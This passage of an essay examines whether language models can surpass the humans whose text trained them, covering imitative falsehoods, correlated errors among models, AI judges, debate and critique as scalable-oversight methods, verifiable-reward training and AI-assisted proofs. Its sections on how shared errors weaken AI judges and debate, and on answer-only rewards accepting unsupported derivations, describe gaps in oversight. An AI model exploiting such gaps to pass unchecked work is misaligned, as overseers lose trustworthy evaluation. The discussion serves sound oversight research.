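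*Skill selection* works when people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, so each scores 60% on an even mix. If each writes 80% of their text in their own field, a model that samples from that text will be right 78% of the time. The model beats both of them without a low temperature. This doesn't contradict Proposition 1, which assumes both are equally likely to answer every question.

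For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of transcendence requires

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

Here r is an expert's expected reward on a question, g is the probability that this expert wrote the answer in the training text, and E is the average over the test questions. Broadly, the better expert on a question must be more likely to have written about it. The condition isn't sufficient. If the lawyer were better than the cryptographer at everything and also wrote more about everything, the condition would hold, but mixing in the cryptographer's answers would still make the model worse than the lawyer.

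In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert different levels of knowledge about them. An expert included a fact with probability

α × (share of the topic the expert knows) + (1 − α)

The researchers tried values of α between 0.8 and 1. At 1, experts never wrote about topics they knew nothing about, while at 0.8 they still included a fifth of the facts they came across in those topics. Given enough experts, the model was almost always right even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to their subjects.

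Selection is meant to explain how a model can cope when non-experts share a misconception. But the simulated experts' false beliefs were still random, so the experiment didn't test that case. The experiment also assumed much more restraint than people show on the internet.

Selection is probably much of the reason chatbots seem superhuman. A chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky better than almost any one person could discuss all three. In the example, selection gives the model a higher overall score than any individual, but its 78% is still below the 90% that each specialist scores in their own field.

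*Skill generalization* covers questions that none of the experts can answer. One expert might know who wrote a film and another which award that writer won, but nobody knows both. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the separate facts and on 80,000 examples of two-step questions where one expert knew both facts. They then asked it two-step questions that needed facts from different experts.

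The model had learned nearly all the separate facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Its score rose steadily with the number of two-step examples in training. Adding varied phrasings of the separate facts raised the score to 37%.

The researchers argued that a model which prefers simple solutions should learn to combine facts once memorising the examples takes more storage than storing the facts. With 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, that condition seems to hold unless combining facts also takes a lot of storage. But the model only partly learned to combine them. This fits Millidge's impression that models are surprisingly bad at putting together what they have read, although the model was small.

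The model did much better when it could write down the intermediate step, naming the writer before the award. It then answered over 60% of the questions correctly. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing down the step turns generalization back into selection, since some expert knows the answer to each step. They leave "skill discovery" out of their taxonomy. Even in their hardest test, every fact the model needed was already in some expert's text.

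## Errors that most writers share, and AI judges that repeat them

The false beliefs in Abreu and colleagues' experiments were random, so no single one could be the most common answer. But many people share the same real misconceptions. If most people who write about cracking your knuckles say it causes arthritis, a model that favours the most common answer will repeat the claim.

### Questions chosen to attract false answers

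In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built a test of such errors. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if a model gives it because it is likely in the training text. Better prediction should make imitative falsehoods more common, although it should fix errors like GPT-3's wrong answer to 1241 × 123, which the model gave because it hadn't learned multiplication well enough.

The researchers wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used this experience to write another 380 without testing them. The 817 questions cover subjects such as health, law, proverbs and conspiracy theories. An answer counted as truthful if it contained nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The researchers scored separately whether answers were informative.

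The best version of GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%. The human scores were 94% and 87%, from one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. Someone answering from memory would presumably do worse, since the researchers chose questions that people get wrong.

Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Small models did better partly because their answers had little substance. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where evasive answers weren't possible.

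Choosing questions that GPT-3 failed was bound to lower its score, and it might have failed some because of odd wording. Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-Neo/J, a family of models they hadn't used to choose the questions, and found the same trend. Rephrasing the questions made little difference. When they changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, as they do on most tests.

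All the models generated their answers at a temperature of zero. A near-zero temperature made two of the chess models play better than the people whose games they were trained on, but here it could only favour the misconception.

### What changed the scores

By January 2025 the trend had reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that the most capable models often scored highest. On a new version with one true and one false answer per question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to a human baseline. Evans, Chua and Lin attribute part of the improvement to post-training that targets truthfulness, because base models score well below chat models that do equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

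According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for example, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and most of the improvement came after reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI hadn't checked whether the feedback data contained the test questions. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that accuracy on the test fell by an average of 25% after such training in the models it covers, mostly because of the supervised fine-tuning.

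Evans and colleagues also report that base models now seem to improve on TruthfulQA with scale. Millidge's argument implies that a better base model should repeat common errors more often. The 2021 results fit that prediction, but the later ones don't. The reason may be that the web also contains many articles correcting misconceptions, and a better model may recognise TruthfulQA questions as the kind those articles answer. The reversal is some evidence against Millidge, but it could have other causes. Developers changed the training text in these years, for instance by filtering for educational pages, and the test's questions and answers have been public since 2021.

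Today's models are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a high score on this test has become hard to interpret. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Negations helped most, because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial. Namjoo and colleagues also cite a small language model that reached 83% from the answers alone. They released a reduced set of 476 questions on which their six features are almost useless.

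Misconceptions that developers haven't targeted may persist longer. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compares people with GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on 28 statements about autism. People were wrong 36.2% of the time and the models 44.8%. About a fifth of the people had a close relationship with an autistic person, which may have taught them things the models hadn't learned from text. GPT-4 did best of the three models but was already old by then, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models.

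### Answers that look like ordinary text

Models can also go wrong when nobody has written down a wrong answer, simply because the right one is unlikely text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (autoregression means next-word prediction), using tasks that can be solved by following a fixed procedure. In one task, GPT-4 had to decode a message in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one, although the procedure is the same for both.

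Suppose the message decodes to "the cat sat on the mud". The model's decoding of the letters might favour "mud" over "mat" by 10 to 1. If "mat" is 50 times as likely as "mud" to follow those words in ordinary text, combining the two makes "mat" the favourite by 5 to 1. A model that decodes more accurately depends less on what people usually write, so the effect should shrink as models improve.

In a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step. The model did much better than earlier ones, but its accuracy at decoding still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more reasoning before giving an improbable answer.

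Earlier models did much worse on rare versions of a task than on common ones. This gap almost disappeared for o1-preview, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking the model to sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. These results are two years old, and a current model that can run code could decode the messages with a short program. On tasks that a short program can't solve, models that are unsure may still favour familiar text, and models trained on similar text would share that bias.

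### Help for people who judge

Errors that models share are a particular problem when one model checks another's work. Much of scalable oversight depends on such checks, and two of its main methods are critique and debate.

In critique, an AI system looks for flaws and a person checks the ones it reports. Someone who would never find the bug in a very long program may be able to confirm that a particular line divides by zero. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. If one claims that a contract lets a tenant leave early, and the other points to a clause on page 40 that forbids it, the judge only has to read that clause. The hope is that false claims give an opponent something to attack, so arguing for the truth becomes the better strategy.

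Neither method works if everyone involved has made the same mistake. If both debaters misread the clause on page 40 the same way, neither will point out the mistake. Developers also often use an AI judge, because people are slow and expensive. A judge trained on much the same text as the model it judges may accept the same wrong answer.

### Different models, the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices would agree 33% of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they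 came from different companies and had different designs.

Some of this agreement would occur without any shared text. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting, and the same wrong option may tempt anyone who half knows the subject. Two models also count as sharing an error when both give the right answer but the answer key is wrong, and this will happen most often among the most accurate models.

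Accuracy creates another difficulty, because two very good models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. If they were unrelated, they would both be right 64% of the time and both be wrong 4% of the time, and they would choose the same wrong option in a third of those shared failures. Their expected agreement is therefore 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The full version also uses the probability that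 each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that the better models' mistakes were more alike. The results varied only slightly with question difficulty, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

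Asking several models and taking a vote therefore helps less than it would with independent judges. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0.44 between judges' errors is enough to make a panel of nine equivalent to two independent judges, the number given in the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models that forecast events, and cites values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By the same formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. This probably overstates the problem, because forecasters who all sensibly give an event a 70% chance will all err in the same direction if it doesn't happen.

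*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. The vote's low score may be partly due to counting weak and strong models' votes equally.

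### Judges that mark by their own answers

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Similar models also tend to be accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, compared with 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama 51%.

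Kim and colleagues show how this can happen when a judge uses its own answers as the answer key. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and when both it and another model are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A weaker model gets 70 right, all among the judge's 80, and a stronger one gets 90 right, including all of the judge's 80.

| | Truly right | Right answers the judge rejects | Wrong answers the judge accepts | Judged right |
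|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 70 | 0 | 12 | 82 |
| Stronger model | 90 | 10 | 6 | 86 |

The real gap of 20 points shrinks to 4. If developers used these marks as rewards, they would penalise the stronger model for ten correct answers and reward it for six wrong ones. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real judges, which overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

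Similarity also matters when a stronger model trains on a weaker model's labels. The stronger model can end up better than its supervisor, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. Goel and colleagues tested this with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, and the strong models gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy). The strong models improved from 75.1% to 82.5% on average, while their supervisors, which had already trained on the tasks, scored 79.2%.

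Goel and colleagues think that part of the gain comes from supervisors passing on knowledge that the strong model lacks. As evidence, they looked at questions that the supervisor got right but that the strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels. When trained on the supervisor's labels instead, the strong model answered 42.2% of these correctly. Some of that is probably luck, because a second training run would get some of the first run's failures right whatever labels it used. The researchers also say that their results are correlations. To show that similarity causes the effects, someone would have to make a model less similar to another without making it worse.

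Whether the shared text causes models to make the same errors is also unproven. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company or with the same underlying design, and Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend in models trained to follow instructions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two different kinds of AI judge made errors in the same places. It lists shared training as one possible cause, along with overly literal reading and unstated conventions among the human raters, and concludes that its data can't separate them. Comparing talkie with its twin trained on web pages would be a better test, because the two have the same design but different training text. If shared text causes shared errors, the twin should agree with other modern models on wrong answers much more often than talkie does.

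### Do people judge better after a debate?

A good test of debate compares people's judgements after a debate with the ones they would have made alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, in five experiments with 507 people. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy was assigned one of the statements to defend in three short turns.

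Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. They started below the 50% expected from guessing, so there were many mistakes to correct, and they finished only modestly above it. When people instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, whether true or false, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The experiments averaged about 100 people each, so the final difference of nine points between debate and a single adviser could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that people judged better with debate than unaided, but it is less clear that they learned anything general about the topic. When the second question was about a related matter that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not statistically significant. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8%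 to 65.3%.

The researchers also made the debaters' task easier by writing the true statement and assigning a debater to defend it. In practice, an AI system would have to come up with the right answer first. If all the available models share a misconception, a debate might be between two wrong answers.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss their verdicts in groups. When the judges were all alike, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in mixed groups, which supports using judges that differ from one another.

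*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) helps explain the mixed results. It tested five pairings of models on programming and logic tasks, with one model proposing an answer, another criticising it and a weaker one judging. Debate beat a single adviser in three of the pairings. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate failed, the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken. A single critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate and took less computation.

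### What judge and model both understand

Training a judge on text similar to the model's also has an advantage. A judge has to understand what someone wants before it can tell whether an answer is good, and people leave much of this unsaid. Someone who asks for help declining a wedding invitation doesn't add that the reply shouldn't criticise the couple's choice of venue. A model learns such expectations from what people write, and so does a judge trained on similar text. Talkie might share few of GPT-5.5's misconceptions, but it would be a poor judge of how to decline an invitation by text message.

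The same conventions can lead models to both right and wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of models was unanimous and wrong on six of 198 science problems, and that only four of those were genuine shared errors. In all four, the models had followed the same convention or rule of thumb, such as giving an enthalpy (a measure of heat content) per mole. People asking a question usually have such a convention in mind, so following it presumably also helped the models agree on right answers elsewhere. If developers chose judges only for making different mistakes, those judges could be worse at understanding what people mean.

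Shared errors therefore matter more for some tasks than for others. A judge that has learned common opinion is well placed to predict whether people would find a reply rude, though models make some odd judgements, such as tolerating kissing at the movies. But common opinion may be the source of the error when a judge has to decide whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Adding more judges trained on the same text won't reliably correct that error. A judge that can run a program or read a measurement, however, has evidence that doesn't depend on what most people have written.

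## Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

Developers can use evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion to train a model as well as to judge it. An early success was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind that learned without any human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it began with random moves, played millions of games against itself and learned from the results. A network that the researchers trained on human games predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. After three days it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

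The rules of Go decide who won, whatever strong players think of the moves, so AlphaGo Zero could learn moves that experts would have rejected. It could also start from random play, because one side wins even a random game and the program can learn from that result. A language model can't start this way, because random tokens would practically never form a correct proof, and the model would have no successes to learn from. Developers therefore start with a pretrained model, which already gets some problems right.

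### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs problems whose answers a program can check, for example by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with an answer key or by running code on a set of tests. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, reasoning step by step before it answers. The checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is exactly right and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable, and the updated model tries the next problems.

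In GRPO, a popular version of this training, the weight of each attempt is

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where the average and the standard deviation come from all the attempts at that problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has an 8% chance of at least one success in eight. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is below 0.1%. So the model learns directly only from problems it already solves now and then, although what it learns there may help it with harder ones later.

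Unlike pretraining, this kind of training uses a checker that scores whether an answer is correct. In the example of Australia's capital, the checker gives "Canberra" a 1 and "Sydney" a 0, regardless of how many people wrote each answer.

Some checks still depend on what people know, since someone has to know the answer to a problem before writing it into an answer key. Tests for a program require less knowledge, since a person can confirm that a list is in alphabetical order without being able to write a fast sorting program. A proof checker such as Lean can even confirm a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before.

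### Could the base model already do it?

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts can solve it in some sense. Researchers measure this kind of ability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The test of talkie's Python programs used pass@100.

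Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that had gone through RLVR, on six sets of maths problems. The trained models were better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Tests on programming and on maths problems with images gave similar results.

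Some of the base models' successes might have been lucky guesses with faulty reasoning. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest questions the models had solved in a set of school maths problems. The base model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programs that pass a full set of tests are also hard to write by luck.

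They conclude that current RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but also makes them lose some other solutions. In one of their runs, the share of training problems the model solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning (distillation) did widen the range of problems it could solve.

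The formula for training with a reward model gives one reason to expect a limit. It multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on the reward. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 5, an answer that the base model gives 1% of the time rises to 60%, but one it gives once in a billion attempts rises only to about one in seven million. However, the formula assumes that training penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, and Yue and colleagues removed that penalty in the runs where they compared training methods. Those runs also used only 2,000 training problems, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would take a model beyond what its base model can do.

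Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that longer reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model beat the starting model over a wide range of attempts per problem, and it solved some tasks on which the starting model had failed every time. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so it wasn't a plain base model, but the comparison still isolates what the longer reinforcement learning added.

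A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. If its chance of success is 0.1% per attempt, it will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Experiments of this kind can therefore show that training made a rare solution common, but not that the solution was impossible before.

### A few different choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for where a trained model differs from its base model. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with RLVR and tested it on 120 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Training raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

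They then built a hybrid of the two models. At each position, both models compute their top-ranked next token. If the two tokens match, the base model writes the next token, and if they differ, the hybrid uses the trained model's top-ranked token. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet the hybrid was right 18.4% of the time, which recovers about 90% of the gain.

A few tokens can have a large effect because everything written after them depends on them. The hybrid's answers were almost twice as long as the base model's. Even forcing the base model to start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised its accuracy to 13.2%.

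The trained model often writes "Wait" before it checks its work. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" by a fixed rule cut its accuracy to 4.5%, presumably because the rule often interrupted reasoning that was going well. In a sample of successful answers, most of the trained model's changes were to ordinary wording, so its advantage doesn't come only from stopping to check its work.

The training also does more than lowering the temperature would. On the 60 most recent problems, always taking the base model's top token gave 15% accuracy, compared with about 10% for ordinary sampling and 23% for the trained model. Another method, which favours whole answers to which the base model assigns high probability, did no better than taking the top token. Picking the most common move removed many blunders in the chess experiments, but here the most probable continuation was often still wrong.

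A larger run gave these results for repeated attempts:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The base model catches up at k = 256, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but some of this may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. The base model also gives more varied answers than the trained model, which makes it more likely to reach the right one by chance.

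The hybrid's lead over the trained model at k = 256 is probably real, but its lead over the base model could be chance. Training seems to have taught the model some good choices but made its answers less varied, and the hybrid keeps most of those choices while losing less of the variety. Zhang, Lu and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that training created reasoning the base model could never have produced.

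### Why reliability matters more on long tasks

The dispute concerns problems that a model can solve in a few pages of reasoning. On longer tasks, it matters much more whether a model can do something reliably or only occasionally. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task in 0.9¹⁰⁰ of its attempts, or about 0.003%. Raising the per-step rate to 99% raises the completion rate to about 37% and reduces the average number of attempts per success from nearly 38,000 to fewer than three.

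The weaker model could do any single step that the better one does. It gets each step right nine times out of ten, and its pass@k on one step approaches 100% after a few attempts. But on a task of 1,000 steps, it would need more than 10⁴⁵ attempts for each success, so no feasible amount of computing would show that it could, in principle, do the task.

If a checker could verify each step as the model took it, allowing two attempts per step would raise the success rate on each step from 90% to 99% without any training. But many long tasks can only be checked at the end, so the model itself has to be reliable. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one. A model that corrects its own mistakes can do much better than these figures, and RLVR can reward that habit too.

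### Proofs nobody had found

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. These zeros govern how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the minimum share of these zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

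On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says he planned to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and guided the work to the right analogous situation, but Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. For instance, Claude proposed a chain of transformations whose length grew with the square root of the problem's size, which Alpöge expected would astonish other mathematicians.

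The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read closely. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the library without errors. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof, and two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent checker took less than 28 minutes to check the full proof.

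A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. Experts in Lean and number theory had therefore examined the short statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement, so people didn't have to check the proof themselves.

The invariant subspace problem followed on December 2. It concerns operators, which are linear rules for moving the points of a space. A subspace is invariant if the operator moves none of its points outside it. Mathematicians had asked whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. An internal Claude model constructed an operator that has none, so the answer is no. Anthropic's researchers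 confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the paper is five pages long.

In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself reports that it independently rebuilt the Lean proof, which passed three checkers. The auditors also made the theorem false by removing the requirement that the subspace be closed, and the proof then failed, as it should.

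In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built similar counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class of spaces that need not have angles. But in 2023 Enflo and Charles Neville each put out a paper arguing that every operator on a Hilbert space of this kind does have such a subspace. Rewarding a model for agreeing with those papers would have trained it towards the wrong answer, whereas Lean's check didn't depend on what any expert believed.

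Nobody had solved either problem before, so both results go beyond what the best person had done. A mathematician and Claude produced the Riemann proof together, so it doesn't show that Claude would have found it alone. The counterexample is stronger evidence of the model's own ability. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports another success, in which an internal OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids.

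### Fifty calculations in physics

In theoretical physics, the comparison is with specialists doing ordinary research. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts for calculations with a definite answer that nobody could guess or look up. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers. One problem takes a published result about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime and asks for its four-dimensional counterpart. An author of the original paper needed about a day to solve it, and the researchers estimate that other experts would have needed several days before modern AI agents existed.

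Without hints, but with access to the web and programming tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right, at an average cost below $3 per problem. Without the web, both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 92%. Many of the problems rely on formulas from the literature, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of it.

This kind of memory comes from pretraining, and breadth of knowledge explains part of the result. The researchers doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. But they also think some models may now be better than the best human researchers at concrete calculations, even within specialised topics.

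Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the researchers can't rule out that solutions had leaked. Two prompts also didn't fully specify their conventions, and the grading accepted every convention the models chose. The researchers describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend an existing result. This requires much less originality than the Riemann proof did, but it is much closer to what most physicists usually do.

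### What these results show about training

The public accounts don't show how much RLVR contributed to these results. The passages that Mowshowitz quotes from Alpöge cover the history of the proof and how he and Claude divided the work, but not how Anthropic trained Claude. Go Check Yourself gives the software versions and the results of each check in great detail, but identifies the source of the argument only as an internal Claude research model. Chandra and colleagues tested models as their developers supplied them, so they can report tools, scores and costs but can't separate the effects of different stages of training.

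A checker can also help without any training. A model that writes a proof in Lean can submit it, read the error messages and try again. Pass@k is then a useful measure, because the checker can pick out one correct attempt among thousands. If a base model had some small chance of writing a proof, a developer with enough computers could obtain that proof without training the model on it. So even if Yue and colleagues are right about the limits of RLVR, a model could still produce proofs that no person had found.

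The results show that a system first trained on human text isn't held to human level where answers can be checked. Millidge, who expects pure prediction to reach a ceiling, had allowed for this possibility. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself.

### Tasks without a check

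Before physicists reach a calculation with a definite answer, they build theories, decide which questions about a theory are worth asking, and turn those questions into something they can calculate. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents working alone have yet to make a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, although they have solved famous problems in mathematics. One likely reason is that mathematicians had already written down their open problems precisely, and a computer can check a proposed proof, whereas testing a new theory of the physical world may take years of experiments.

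In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Rewarding models for correct answers could produce such a gap, but it could also teach them habits that help on open-ended tasks, such as checking their work and abandoning a bad approach. Evidence on how far these habits carry over is limited.

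*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory. The best scored above 95%, but models sometimes reached a correct answer by reasoning that didn't support it. A reward based only on the final answer can't discourage this, because a sound derivation and a lucky one receive the same reward. The lucky one would badly serve anyone who wants to use the derivation or learn from it.

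*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) graded derivations in more detail, with separate criteria for each part of a problem. On 43 problems about what follows when a theory's conditions change, five models solved between 19% and 74% without outside help. Four completed more problems when they had tools, but they still made conceptual errors and left out necessary arguments. The researchers also trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems generated by the same method, and its score on a separate science test from OpenAI rose from 61% to 72%. This suggests that training on one set of problems can improve performance on another, at least when both have answers that can be graded.

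According to Mowshowitz, someone asked Claude how likely an effort like Alpöge's was to succeed within 40 days. Claude put the chance at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Human forecasters did badly too. A week before the announcement, they still expected a proof around 2035. One bad forecast proves little, but it is a reminder that a model can be good at proofs without having good judgement about them. Forecasts can eventually be checked, but too slowly to provide thousands of rewards a day.

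None of these results compares a model before and after RLVR on work that has no automatic check. To test this directly, researchers could use RLVR to train a model only on mathematics and code, then ask experts to compare its research plans with those of the same model before RLVR, without telling them which was which. Even this would measure only what the experts can recognise. If the trained model proposed a plan that would succeed in ten years for reasons they didn't understand, they might well prefer the other model's plan.

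Training has the same problem, because it cannot reward work that no critic can judge. A plan's real results would be a better reward than the experts' opinion, but they would come ten years too late to train the model that wrote the plan.

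## OpenAI's experiment with weak supervisors and strong models

When nobody can judge a model's work reliably, developers can still train it on unreliable judgements. The model may copy its supervisors' mistakes, or it may become better than they are, which is called weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which started a field of research. Sutskever, who took part in the work, hoped that year to get better-than-human answers from models trained on ordinary text.

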